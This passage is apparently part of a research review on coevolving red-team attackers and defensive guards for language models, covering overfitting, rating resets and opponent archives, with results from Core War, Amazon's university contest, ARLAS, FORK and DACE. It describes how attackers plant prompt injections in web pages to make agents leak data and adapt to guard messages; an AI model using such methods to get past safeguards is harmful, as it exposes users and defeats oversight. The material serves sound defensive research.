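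Testers need the held-out score as well as the gap, because a small gap doesn't make an attacker strong. An attacker that wins 45% of the time against both groups has no gap, but it is worse against unseen guards than the attacker that wins 50% of the time against them.

The choice of held-out opponents for testing a player depends on what it may have overfitted to. An attacker that has overfitted to one guard exploits a quirk of that guard and fails against a second guard from the same pool. Defenders can also overfit to a single opponent, which may be why PRPO's jailbreak guard let through twice as many of the final attackers' prompts when it had trained against a frozen attacker. A defender that has overfitted to a whole pool beats every attacker in it but loses to new attackers built the same way, for example in a separate run.

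A defender can also overfit to attack methods, so that it handles new attacks only when they come from a familiar method, as with the model that CHASE hardened on a single method. To detect this, testers have to hold out entire methods. Defenses tested only on fixed attacks have also often failed against adaptive ones. They fail partly because an attacker that can adapt is harder for any defense to stop, even one that hasn't overfit.

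### Programs that fight in Core War

The clearest experiment on this question uses Core War, a 1984 programming game. Short programs called warriors share a block of computer memory, and each is written to crash the others while it keeps running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise warriors, and kept the ones that fought best.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 steps per search. Together, the evolved programs beat or matched 283 of the 294 (96.3%), but a single evolved program beat or matched only 27.9% on average. They conclude that the programs are brittle and have probably overfitted to their training opponents.

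The overfitting gap is the difference between how often the evolved programs beat their own training opponents and the 28% they managed against human programs generally. Kumar and colleagues don't report the first figure. The 96.3% counts every human program that at least one evolved program could handle, and a large collection can reach a high total without any specialists. If each program beat a random 28% of opponents, 20 programs would be enough to cover 99.9% of them. The win rate against training opponents can't be above 96.3%, since every such win also counts toward the collective total, so the gap is at most about 68 points.

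Training against one opponent also helped the programs against others. Warriors that the language model wrote without search beat only 1.7% of the human-written programs. The 1.7% excludes ties, so it isn't strictly comparable with 27.9%, but ties are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

In the second experiment, the opponents changed from round to round. Each of the 96 runs started from a different human-written program. In each round, Kumar and colleagues searched for a new champion that could beat the most recent champions, and they varied the number of these opponents from one to ten. They then tested the champions against 317 human-written programs.

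The champions became more general over the rounds, improving against outside opponents at every history length, even when each new champion had to beat only the previous one. A longer history mainly reduced cycling, in which three champions beat one another in a rock-paper-scissors pattern. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of these cycles with a history of ten than with a history of one. One possible reason the short-history runs still improved is that every search began with all the earlier champions as starting material, so a run could keep useful old code after it stopped facing the old opponents.

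Champions from different runs also slowly became more alike in their results against the human programs, though not in their source code. If each run had fitted its own opponents, the champions should have kept different strengths and weaknesses. This convergence was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs.

Some of the gain in generality could come from extra search, since late-round champions took more search to produce than first-round ones. Kumar and colleagues report no run that spent the same total search on one unchanging opponent. Even a late champion can have many weaknesses. One that they picked out as a strong example still lost to about 15% of the human programs.

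For red-teaming, the collective figure is more relevant to attackers, because a tester can run 294 narrow attackers against a product and collect every failure they find. The individual figure is more relevant to defenders, because a company usually deploys only one, which has to face every attacker.

Core War differs from red-teaming in ways that limit the comparison. A simulator decides who wins in Core War, so no program can exploit a judge's mistakes. All the programs have the same job, and none is penalized for excessive caution, whereas a guard that blocks everything is useless. The old champions also stay fixed, and the language model's weights never change. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* summary suggests that such algorithms could help automate red-teaming, but the project didn't test this. The experiments are good evidence that search against one opponent can produce a narrow player,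 but they aren't a basis for predicting the size of the gap between language models.

### One attacker, four targets

In tests on language models, the choice of target can affect attack success more than the choice of guard. Shen and colleagues used ACEA to run one attacker against two guards. One is a three-stage classifier that screens both requests and answers, and the other is a minimal filter that asks a language model a single yes-or-no question. They tested each guard with a large target model and with one about forty times smaller. The table gives the attack success rate over thirty rounds for each combination of guard and target.

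| Guard | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage, large model | 0% | 3.3% | – | 0% |
| Three-stage, small model | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Minimal, large model | 4.4% | 0% | – | 63.3% |
| Minimal, small model | 13.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 70.0% |
| Minimal, small model, target told to be permissive | 10.0% | – | – | – |

ACEA didn't record which model was the target, so Shen and colleagues later worked out the names from request logs, with less certainty for the two Google models. The attacker was also in a different state for the GPT-4o runs, so those results are harder to compare with the others.

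With the weakest guard, the attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against Ministral and in none against Gemini. A tester who used only Gemini would have concluded that all four guards were about equally good. By raw score, the tester would have ranked the large three-stage classifier last because of a single successful attack. With Ministral as the target, the same classifier stopped every attack, while the minimal filters let through about two-thirds. The guards' results with Gemini differ so little that an algorithm selecting on them could keep a guard that does hardly anything.

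Testing only with Ministral would show which guard design is stronger, but it would greatly overstate the danger to a product built on Gemini, which refused nearly everything by itself.

Results from 30 rounds are noisy, but not noisy enough to explain the difference between 0% and 70%. Zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and three runs of the weakest guard with GPT-4o gave 20%, 0% and 20%.

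The table shows that results depend on the target, but it doesn't show overfitting. Shen and colleagues let the attacker adapt during the thirty rounds of each pairing, then cleared its memory. To measure overfitting, they would have had to let it adapt to one target and then test it on another.

### Five attackers, five defenders

Amazon's contest between university teams is closer to coevolution, because both sides revised their systems between tournaments. Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Arena*, give the formulas behind the rankings:

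Attacker's score = average over opponents of (attack success rate × diversity ÷ 100)

Defender's score = average defense rate × (usefulness ÷ 100)⁴

Because the score depends on the fourth power of usefulness, even a small loss of usefulness lowers it sharply. In the first tournament, one defender stopped 87.1% of attacks, the second-best rate, but its usefulness had fallen to 74.7% of the original model's, so it scored only about 27 and finished fourth. Defenders earned no credit that year for exceeding the original model's usefulness. In its *Call for Proposals* for the contest's second year, Amazon promised to rank defenders on improvements in usefulness as well as on security.

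The next table gives the raw attack success rates that Sahai and colleagues published for the first tournament. Attackers and defenders are numbered by final rank, and each entry comes from 200 conversations.

| Attacker | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 42.5% | 59.5% | 33.5% | 59.0% | 44.2% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% | 14.0% | 67.5% | 38.5% |
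| 3 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 63.0% | 6.5% | 79.0% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 23.5% | 48.0% | 4.5% | 61.0% | 28.3% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 14.5% |

Differences between defenders account for about 65% of the variation in this table, and differences between attackers for only 17%. The rest comes from particular pairings and is about 20 times what sampling noise would produce. Attacker 3 had the highest success rate of the five against defenders 3 and 5 and the lowest against defenders 1 and 2, so its rank in a tournament would depend on which defenders were in the pool. This is specialization but not necessarily overfitting, since an attacker can be specialized before it faces any opponents.

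A pool can also lack the one opponent that would expose a defender's weakness. In the third tournament, the second-ranked defender lost 65.5% of its conversations with the top attacker and at most 18% with any other. Without the top attacker, its average loss rate would have been 5%, lower than the 7% of the defender that finished first. The top attacker was stronger against every defender, but that explains only part of the difference. This defender's loss rate was 60 percentage points higher against the top attacker than against the rest, compared with 17 to 44 points for the other four defenders.

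Rankings changed a lot between tournaments. RedTWIZ, an attacker from NOVA University Lisbon, finished fourth (with a score of 27.8), then second (34.9), then last (12.3). It was then a runner-up in the final (SiliconANGLE, 2025), although a panel of experts helped decide that result. Goyal and colleagues think the rankings changed partly because defenders learned to stop the attacks that had worked best in earlier tournaments.

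If the defenders overfit, they may have learned the attacks they met without becoming much harder to attack in general. Sahai and colleagues write that the defenders became consistently safer, but the average attack success rate over all pairings was 31%, 33% and 27% in the three tournaments. The top attacker's score rose from 36.4 in the second tournament to 55.9 in the third. Because the attackers were changing too, these figures don't show whether the defenders overfit. Running the first tournament's attackers against the last tournament's defenders would have helped, but neither Amazon paper reports such a test.

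*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) reports that one attacker's overall success rate in the second tournament ranged from 15.5% to 66% depending on the defender, and the success rate of its most-used strategy ranged from 16% to 77%. The paper also cites a case where the ranking of two existing attack methods reversed between two Llama models. One method's success rate fell from 34.5% on a small model to 17% on a larger one, while the other's rose from 18.7% to 36%.

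The same team came close to measuring the overfitting gap for an attacker. They trained a small network to steer an attacking model, using conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then tested the attacker against Llama and three other models. The success rate rose by 1.25 percentage points on Llama and by 0.5 to 3.75 points on the others. These results show no sign of overfitting, but the attacker had learned too little for the test to be informative. The published percentages suggest about 400 conversations per figure, in which case chance alone would typically move each difference by about three points.

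### When only one product matters

A company that sells one product might want a specialized attacker, because an attacker that fits that product closely should find more of its failures.

RedTWIZ provides some support for this. When it used its seven attack strategies equally often, it succeeded in 29% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it favored the strategies that had worked in 200 trial conversations, success rose to between 57% and 70.5%, depending on the selection rule. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Amazon Nova Pro, where most attacks already worked, success rose by only five to eight points. Horal and colleagues used the same judge models to guide the choice of strategy and to score the results, so some of the gain may come from the judges' mistakes. In a separate test, about one in eight conversations that their code judge flagged as malicious were false alarms.

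A company can specialize too far even with one product, though the reply is right about finding failures. On Llama, one selection rule used a single strategy in 147 of 200 conversations and succeeded 85% of the time. The rule that Horal and colleagues chose for the tournaments used no strategy in more than 57 conversations and succeeded 84% of the time, while testing the product against a wider range of attacks. They chose it partly because they worried that the other rules would overfit to a defender's short-term weaknesses.

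Specialization is a bigger problem when the company uses the attacker to measure progress. Once the developers train the product on that attacker's attacks, the attacker's success rate will fall, even if a new attacker would succeed as often as it would have before the training. To measure progress, the company needs an attacker that can adapt to the updated product.

Amazon's rules encouraged attackers that could adapt to each defender. From the second tournament on, each attacker had 200 unscored conversations with each defender before the scored ones. Amazon hid the defenders' identities and barred teams from changing their systems by hand between the two sets of conversations, so any adaptation had to be automatic. A company can reuse such an attacker after every update to its model, but it has to rebuild one that fits only the current version.

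## Do periodic rating resets prevent cycling or overfitting?

A rating reset sets every player's rating back to a common value, such as 1200. It doesn't change the players' weights or prompts, the pool's membership, or which defenders each attacker can beat. A reset could therefore stop cycling or overfitting only by changing which players meet or which ones survive. No published experiment in red-teaming or coevolution appears to compare the same run with and without resets, so the arguments for and against them rest on arithmetic and related practices.

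In the three-by-three example, the attackers switch from A to C to B and back to A because each switch raises their chance of winning from 10% to 90%. Resetting the ratings between switches doesn't change those chances, so the attackers make the same switches. If every attacker plays every defender equally often, a reset hardly changes the ratings either, because all six players average 0.5 and their ratings are already close to the common value they would be reset to. An Elo rating only averages over rock-paper-scissors results, although *RoboPhD* credits Elo with accommodating them.

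Resetting ratings does not prevent overfitting, because an attacker that has overfitted to its training guards will regain its high rating by beating the same guards again.

### Matchmaking after a reset

A reset does change who plays whom if the system pairs players by rating. In the earlier example, PRPO's 120-point window splits four adapters into two groups that never meet. A reset would bring all four within range, probably for 15 to 20 matches each, and matches between the groups would show which is stronger. But a wider window or an occasional random pairing would also let the groups meet, without discarding any results.

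In other systems, a reset would undo useful matchmaking. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) trains a language model through contests with other models and favors opponents with ratings close to its own, so that it meets stronger ones as it improves. If a reset made all ratings equal, the system would choose opponents at random until the ratings separated again.

### How long a rating takes to recover

A player's true strength is the rating at which Elo's predictions match its results. When the players in a match are rated about equally, the match removes this share of a rating error on average:

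Share removed = K × (ln 10 ÷ 400) × 0.25

With K = 32, each match corrects about 4.6% of the remaining rating error. Half the error is gone after about 15 matches, 31% remains after 25, and 9% remains after 50. An attacker 100 points better than the common reset value would regain about 69 points after 25 matches.

A larger K speeds up recovery but makes the ratings noisier. The table assumes a player of constant strength whose opponents have accurate ratings. The last column is the long-run standard deviation of the player's rating due to chance alone.

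| K | Error removed per match | Matches to halve an error | Long-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 48 | 30 points |
| 20 | 2.9% | 24 | 42 points |
| 32 | 4.6% | 15 | 53 points |
| 40 | 5.8% | 12 | 60 points |

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It replayed one log of online games with every player starting at 1500, and estimated a game-playing program's lead over 14,613 other players. The lower bound on that lead was +66 points with K = 10, −7 with K = 20 and −102 with K = 40. Leaving out players with fewer than 100 games, a group that would include everyone just after a reset, raised the K = 20 bound to +17.

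Early decisions after a reset depend largely on chance. Over 25 matches, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.10, or roughly 70 Elo points. PRPO's adapters play about 25 rounds between replacements. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) provides even less data for its ratings. It rates coding agents with K = 32 and samples the higher-rated ones more often, but a run lasts only 15 iterations with two working agents in each. Resetting the ratings halfway through would erase most of the little information they contained.

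The extra randomness can occasionally help. In the example with a second copy of defender X, an algorithm that removes the lowest-rated attacker tends to remove B, the only one that reliably beats Y. With well-established ratings and K = 32, it would remove B about 81% of the time. If the removal came 25 matches after a reset, that would fall to about 71%. The same randomness would also protect an attacker that is simply weak.

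### When old ratings are worse than none

The best argument for resets is that players change. Tang and colleagues point out that results between two tennis players can shift dramatically over the years, and a model in training can change much faster than that. An attacker may still have a high rating that it earned against weak defenders before its last update.

A reset makes a player's rating more accurate only if the common starting value is closer to the player's current strength than the old rating is. Suppose an attacker is rated 1300 but its strength has fallen to 1220. Resetting it to 1200 cuts the error from 80 points to 20. If its strength has fallen only to 1280, the same reset raises the error from 20 points to 80. Because a periodic reset gives every player the same rating, it improves some ratings and worsens others.

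A one-time reset is easiest to defend after a sudden change that affects everyone, such as a new target model or a new judge. If only the judge has changed, though, testers who saved the conversations can have the new judge regrade them and keep the evidence. Routine resets are harder to defend, because ordinary Elo updates already remove most of an old error within 50 matches.

*RoboPhD* argues for keeping ratings rather than resetting them, because an agent can then join at any time and still be compared fairly with agents that joined earlier, much as chess players enter their first tournaments in different years. This works best if agents don't change after they join.

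In red-teaming, the closest practice to a rating reset is how PRPO rates new adapters. Pahwa and colleagues give each replacement the mean rating of its population, so that it has peers within rating range in the next round. This resets a quarter of the ratings every 50 rounds, but each reset rating goes to a new player, so the practice gives no evidence about resetting the ratings of players that stay. The mean may also be too low, because the new adapter comes from the fitter survivors. Another option is a fixed entry rating, as in *Impartial Games* (2022), which trained agents to play Nim and started every new agent at 1000.

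### Better ways to handle stale ratings

Testers can refit the ratings using only recent matches. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a simple fitting method that repeats Elo updates with K = 2 over the whole set of results until the ratings converge. If the set contains each player's last 100 matches, the standard error is about 35 points. A reset empties the window of results, which then slowly grows again, so the precision of the ratings depends on how recently the last reset happened. A window of constant length avoids this, although old results still count in full until they drop out.

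Another remedy is to keep a few frozen opponents whose ratings never change. They give the scale a fixed point, which a reset doesn't. A player rated 1200 after one reset may be much stronger than a player rated 1200 after the previous one. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) refits its ratings with the initial agent fixed at 0.

Fixing one player's rating isn't enough if later players never play against that player. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) set the rating of its first, random network to 0, but estimated each later network's rating only from the matches that decided whether to promote it. This biased the ratings upward, because a network promoted partly by luck kept the extra points, which carried over into its successors' ratings. Current players should play the frozen ones directly. The frozen players should also vary in strength, because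 a match with a 99% favorite provides only about 4% as much information as an even one.

Frozen opponents can reveal a cycle, as can the saved defenders in a cross-play matrix. But if the tester uses frozen opponents to help select attackers, the attackers can overfit to them, so the tester needs different opponents for the final evaluation.

Rating systems that model uncertainty handle stale results more selectively than resets do. Mark Glickman's Glicko-2 tracks the uncertainty of each rating, as TrueSkill does. It also stores a volatility for each player, which rises when results are erratic and lets the rating move faster. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) uses Glicko-2 to rate a generator that plants faults in data systems against a solver that looks for them. The solver wins only if it names the right cause and has inspected enough of the supporting evidence. A solver rating below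 the starting value of 1500 means the solver is losing ground to the current generator.

In a rating system that tracks uncertainty, testers who change a player can raise its uncertainty without changing its rating. Suppose an attacker rated 1300 performs like a 1200-rated player over its next 25 matches. If its uncertainty was 50 points, its new rating is about 1266, because the old results still count for a lot. If the testers had first raised the uncertainty to 200 points, the new rating would be about 1211. This gives most of the benefit of a reset for players that changed, without discarding what is known about the others. A selection algorithm can also use the uncertainty to avoid deleting players whose ratings are still guesses. For a red-teaming run that has to select on ratings while its models are learning, raising uncertainty is a better choice than periodic resets.

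### Resetting the players

Some systems reset the players themselves, which can change a contest much more than resetting their ratings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Besides the main agents, which never reset, DeepMind trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses. A main exploiter played only against the main agents. Once it won more than 70% of its matches or ran out of time, it returned to its starting weights, which came from imitating human games.

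An exploiter is supposed to overfit, because its task is to find a weakness in one opponent. Resetting it to its starting point discards a specialty it no longer needs, and the next search may find a different weakness. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) says these resets are meant to extend the diversity of the league. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a similar system that resets its exploiter every generation, and says new playing styles may be discovered. Neither claim compares exploiters with and without resets. The red-teaming equivalent would be to periodically restart an attacker from the base model and train it against the current defender.

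A restarted player needs time to catch up with opponents that never stopped training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that even PopuLoRA's new adapters, which inherit most of their parents' abilities, took 10 to 20 training steps to recover to their parents' level. PopuLoRA replaces its lowest-rated members every 10 steps, so it may judge a new adapter before it has recovered. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which trained simulated soccer players, used a "burn-in" period to prevent this. A player had to learn from 400 million more frames of play before it could be replaced again or serve as a parent. A similar delay would make sense after any reset of players or ratings.

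In ACEA, Shen and colleagues clear the attacker's memory before each pairing to make comparisons fair. Otherwise, the fourth defense in a sequence would face an attacker with 90 rounds of experience and might look worse than the first for that reason alone. Clearing the memory makes the order of the tests irrelevant, but it also prevents the attacker from building on what it learned from earlier defenders, so it suits evaluation better than training.

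### Resetting the reference policy

Some self-play methods penalize a player for moving too far from a reference policy, often an earlier version of its own policy, and update that reference during training. Among resets, the evidence for preventing cycling is strongest for these updates, but it comes from small games.

Two players that keep adjusting to each other in a game like rock-paper-scissors can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Pulling each player toward a reference policy can make them spiral inward instead. If the reference is fixed, the pull never stops, so the players settle slightly away from the equilibrium. R-NaD, which DeepMind used to train a program for the board game Stratego, avoids this by regularly replacing the reference with the current policy. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) instead uses a running average of the player's past policies, and proves that players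 who start close enough to certain equilibria converge to them.

When the reference is updated matters because an old one can pull a player back to a policy that opponents easily exploit. A reference replaced every 200 training updates is 100 updates old on average but reaches 200 just before it changes, while a running average can stay about 100 updates old throughout. When Savcı compared these two settings, training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with the periodic reference and in none of 40 with the running average. Over the full range of settings, the two methods' collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable, and a periodic reference could match the running average if it changed about twice as often. Neither method had an advantage in games where ordinary self-play didn't cycle.

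PRPO penalizes adapters for moving away from a fixed reference, the frozen base model, while PopuLoRA has no such penalty. Updating PRPO's reference might reduce cycling, but nobody has tested this. It could also let a defender drift further from the base model's ordinary behavior, so testers would have to check that the defender was still useful.

### An experiment that would settle the question

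PRPO's code-review contest would be a good place to test rating resets. The experimenters would first have to make it replace the lowest-rated adapter, because at present its ratings affect only matchmaking and the choice of the final defender. They could then compare four groups of runs:

1. Ratings persist throughout.
2. All ratings return to 1200 after each replacement.
3. Ratings return to 1200 for matchmaking, but replacement uses a second set that persists.
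4. Ratings persist, but the system removes an adapter at random.

The fourth group is needed because resets make selection noisier. If resets beat persistent ratings but do no better than random removal, the benefit probably comes from the added noise. All four groups need the same starting adapters, tasks and number of matches. Cross-play matrices would show whether resets reduce cycling and forgetting, and tests against attackers from separate runs would show whether they reduce overfitting.

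Differences between methods in PRPO's published comparisons had a standard error of about half a point. If that figure comes from 12 runs per method, a test would need about 16 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.2-point difference in accuracy, and more than 90 to have the same chance of detecting a half-point difference. A run takes about eight hours on a four-GPU machine, so the test with 16 runs per group would need roughly 500 machine-hours.

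Experimenters could first recalculate the ratings from a finished run's match log with and without resets, which would take much less compute. The Generals.io researchers recalculated ratings this way with different values of K. If both versions would nearly always have removed the same adapters, resets are unlikely to affect evolution through replacement, and the experimenters could drop the second group.

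## Does keeping old opponents in the pool prevent forgetting and cycling?

Keeping old opponents in the pool penalizes forgetting, because a defender that loses an old ability starts losing matches again. The developers of three red-teaming systems have trained defenders with and without earlier opponents, and all three found that the defender that kept facing them was harder to attack. Only one group measured forgetting, though, and two of the comparisons rest largely on single training runs.

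### Why a mixed pool stops the circle

In the three-by-three example, each defender loses 90% of the time to one attacker (X to A, Y to B, and Z to C). But a defending side that picks X, Y or Z with equal probability holds every attacker to 50%. Attacker A, for instance, wins (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 50% of its matches. The attacking side gains nothing by switching attackers, which removes the incentive that drove the cycle.

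This protects a company only if it runs all three guards and picks one at random for each conversation. If it deploys only Z, the saved copies of X and Y don't protect its users. Even with random selection, an attacker who makes three independent tries, each with a 50% chance of success, will succeed at least once 87.5% of the time.

A single model has to learn to handle all three attackers on its own. The table gives each attacker's chance of winning. Suppose a new defender, W, holds each attacker to 30%.

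| Defender | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| W | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When A is the only opponent, Z scores higher than W, so selection discards W, the better defender. W scores best when the pool contains A, B and C. An archive of old attackers therefore favors an all-round defender if one appears, but it can't create one. Such a defender may not exist if handling all three attackers would mean refusing too many harmless requests.

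### Which old opponents to play

The hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed in 1997, is the oldest of the main designs for coevolution. As Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe it, the algorithm stores the best member of each population in every generation, then scores new candidates against stored opponents as well as current ones. This doesn't guarantee that new candidates can beat every old opponent, because a candidate can lose to a few stored opponents and still survive by beating the rest.

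In fictitious play, a game theory method George Brown proposed in 1951, each side plays the best reply in each round to the average of everything the other side has played so far. If A and X start, and a side changes player only when another would do strictly better, the attackers play A for 2 rounds, C for 5 and B for 9 before they return to A. The latest attacker keeps cycling, but ever more slowly, and each attacker's share of the history approaches one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Her proof doesn't cover the latest player, which is usually the one a developer would deploy.

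Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), choose the mix more deliberately:

1. Play every saved attacker against every saved defender and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game and find its equilibrium mixes of attackers and defenders, as Nash averaging does.
3. Train a new attacker against the mix of defenders and a new defender against the mix of attackers.
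4. Add both to the pool and repeat.

Starting from A and X, this procedure adds Z, C, Y and B, in that order. Those are also the first four switches in the six-step cycle, which then brought back X and A. PSRO instead stops, because all six players are in the pool and nobody can beat an equal mix by more than 50%.

PSRO grew partly out of research on coevolution. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, lists the "Nash memory", an archive that Ficici and Pollack proposed in 2003, as one of PSRO's forerunners. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) lists several older methods as special cases of PSRO. One is fictitious play, a version of which results from using equal weights in step 2 instead of the solution of the game.

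AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used a simpler rule. Vinyals and colleagues had its main agents play many of their training matches against saved opponents, and chose the ones that were hard to beat more often:

Weight of an opponent = (1 − win rate against it)^p

The setting p controls how strongly the rule favors hard opponents. Suppose an agent beats 49 saved opponents 90% of the time and always loses to a fiftieth. Under equal weights, the fiftieth opponent gets 2% of the matches, so ignoring it barely lowers the agent's overall win rate. With p = 2, it gets 67%. The rule is a heuristic with no proof of convergence, but it needs only a win rate for each opponent and doesn't require solving a game. When Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods, plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but was more prone to forgetting.

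### What the guarantees assume

PSRO has the strongest guarantee of the four designs. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its mix of strategies approaches an equilibrium of the full game as long as each side keeps adding new ones, according to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022). With three attackers and three defenders, four additions are enough to reach it. There are far too many ways to attack a language model for a run to try them all, so we can infer little from this long-run guarantee about the result of a four-round run.

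*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the guarantees also fail outside such games. Amazon's contest falls outside them, and so does ARLAS, one of the systems discussed below. In ARLAS, the defender loses a point if it leaks private information, but both sides lose a point if the defender fails at its task. Because both sides can lose a point at once, the game isn't zero-sum, although its developers call it that.

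Even where the guarantee holds, the original PSRO paper warns that a player trained only against equilibrium strategies may not cope with situations those strategies never produce. This matters for safety because a guard could learn to stop every attack a clever attacker would choose and still mishandle a clumsy one that no attacker in the mix tries. Giving every stored opponent a small share of the mix is an easy precaution.

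### Three comparisons in red-teaming

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The defender is an agent that carries out tasks on web pages while holding made-up personal details, and the attacker plants text in the pages to make the agent leak them. The agent trains against all earlier versions of the attacker, drawn with equal probability. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of reusing tricks that work only on outdated agents.

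In *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker and a guard each improve by revising a written library of lessons, without any change to model weights. FORK keeps every version of both libraries. The guard approves or rejects each action that an agent proposes, and explains each rejection in a message that the attacker can also read.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) stores successful attack prompts instead of the attackers that generated them, and mixes old prompts into the defender's training.

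The table compares each full system with a version that trained only on the latest opponents or on fresh attacks. All figures are attack success rates. AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt injections that don't adapt to the defender, and WildJailbreak is a set of 2,000 adversarial prompts. In FORK-World, the attacker adapts to every message from the guard.

| System | Test | With old opponents | Without |
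|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | Final attacker from the full system | 34% | 41% |
| ARLAS | Final attacker from the version without old opponents | 6% | 10% |
| ARLAS | AgentDojo | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| FORK | FORK-World | 31.1% | 36.2% |
| FORK | AgentDojo | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| DACE | WildJailbreak | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| DACE | The run's own attacks from training step 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% |

All seven differences favor keeping old opponents. But none of the three groups measured cycling in the version without old opponents, so the best evidence on cycling is still Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiment, where a longer history of opponents reduced cycling.

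### Sampling every earlier attacker equally

The first ARLAS row is less convincing than it looks, because the full system's agent had trained against earlier versions of that attacker and the other agent had not. In the second row, the advantage is reversed because the attacker came from the version without old opponents. That version's agent had trained alongside the attacker but still leaked more often than the full system's agent, which had never trained against it. Wang and colleagues averaged these results over three training runs with Gemma3 12B, and the standard errors were about two points or less in the first row and below one point in the second.

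On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the untrained model and slightly more often against the agent trained without old opponents. But SPAG, an older method that also trains against only the latest opponent, matched ARLAS at 5.4%, so keeping old attackers is not the only way to reach that rate. SPAG also has a different training objective from ARLAS, and it did worse than ARLAS against ARLAS's strongest attacker, which succeeded against it 45% of the time.

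Wang and colleagues also tested saved attackers against saved agents. Attackers from iteration 5 succeeded 24% of the time against the agent from the same iteration and 19% of the time against the final agent, from iteration 15. For attackers from iteration 10, the rate fell from 31% to 25%. The final agent had not forgotten how to resist these earlier attackers. But we can't tell whether keeping old opponents in the pool was the reason without the same results for an agent trained only on the latest attackers.

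### Choosing opponents by solving the game

FORK follows PSRO more closely. Its training set has 65 pairs of goals, one harmful and one harmless, set in the same simulated world, and a program checks which goals took effect. A round goes roughly like this:

1. For each saved attacker and guard, record the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves within five attempts. It reads the guard's messages between attempts.
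2. Solve the resulting table for the mix of attackers that is hardest for the guards and the mix of guards that is hardest for the attackers.
3. Blend a small equal share of every saved version into each mix, so that none drops out completely.
4. Pick up to three opponents from the mix and play them.
5. Revise one side's library in light of the results. The next round revises the other side's.

The table counts only successful attacks, so a guard that rejected everything would look perfect. Man and colleagues therefore also test each guard on harmless goals with no attacker present and use those results when they revise the guard's library.

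Before any training, 39.3% of attacks on FORK-World succeeded against the guard. Training against only the latest opponent lowered this rate to 36.2%, and the full method lowered it to 31.1%. Training against only the fixed initial attacker lowered it to 35.8%. On this benchmark, an evolving attacker was no better for training than a fixed one until the guard also faced the attacker's earlier versions. Under attack, the agent completed 68.4% of harmless tasks with the full method and 67.5% with the version that used only the latest opponent, so the full method's advantage didn't come from blocking more legitimate work.

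The 5.1-point lead suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The comparison used 474 scenarios, which gives a standard error of about 3 points if the two guards' results are independent. Using the same scenarios for both should make the error smaller. But Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies from run to run. The 0.6-point difference on AgentDojo is even weaker evidence.

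The experiment also doesn't show which part of the method helped, because the comparison version, unlike full FORK, both ignores old opponents and doesn't solve the game. A version that picked old opponents at random, as ARLAS does, would have separated the two effects.

After training, Man and colleagues played all the saved versions against one another on the 65 training pairs. No attacker was strongest against every guard. The third trained attacker did best against the first three guards, the second against the fourth guard, and the fourth against the last. Man and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the whole pool, since a guard trained against only the latest attacker would miss the others' strengths. The split could also be noise, because even if the four trained attackers were equally good, one of them would be the best against all five guards less than 1% of the time by chance.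 Each new attacker's gain against the current guard was also small, at one to three of the 65 goals.

The archive had a second use that doesn't depend on that pattern. It let Man and colleagues deploy the guard from the second update instead of the final one. That guard had the lowest average and worst-case success rates on the training goals. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the untrained guard, 36.5% after the first update and 32.7% after the second, and the last two updates brought no further improvement.

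### Replaying old attacks

DACE's archive is a scored list of prompts. Each stored attack has a tally of successes and failures, from which the system estimates how dangerous it still is:

Estimated success rate = (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures)

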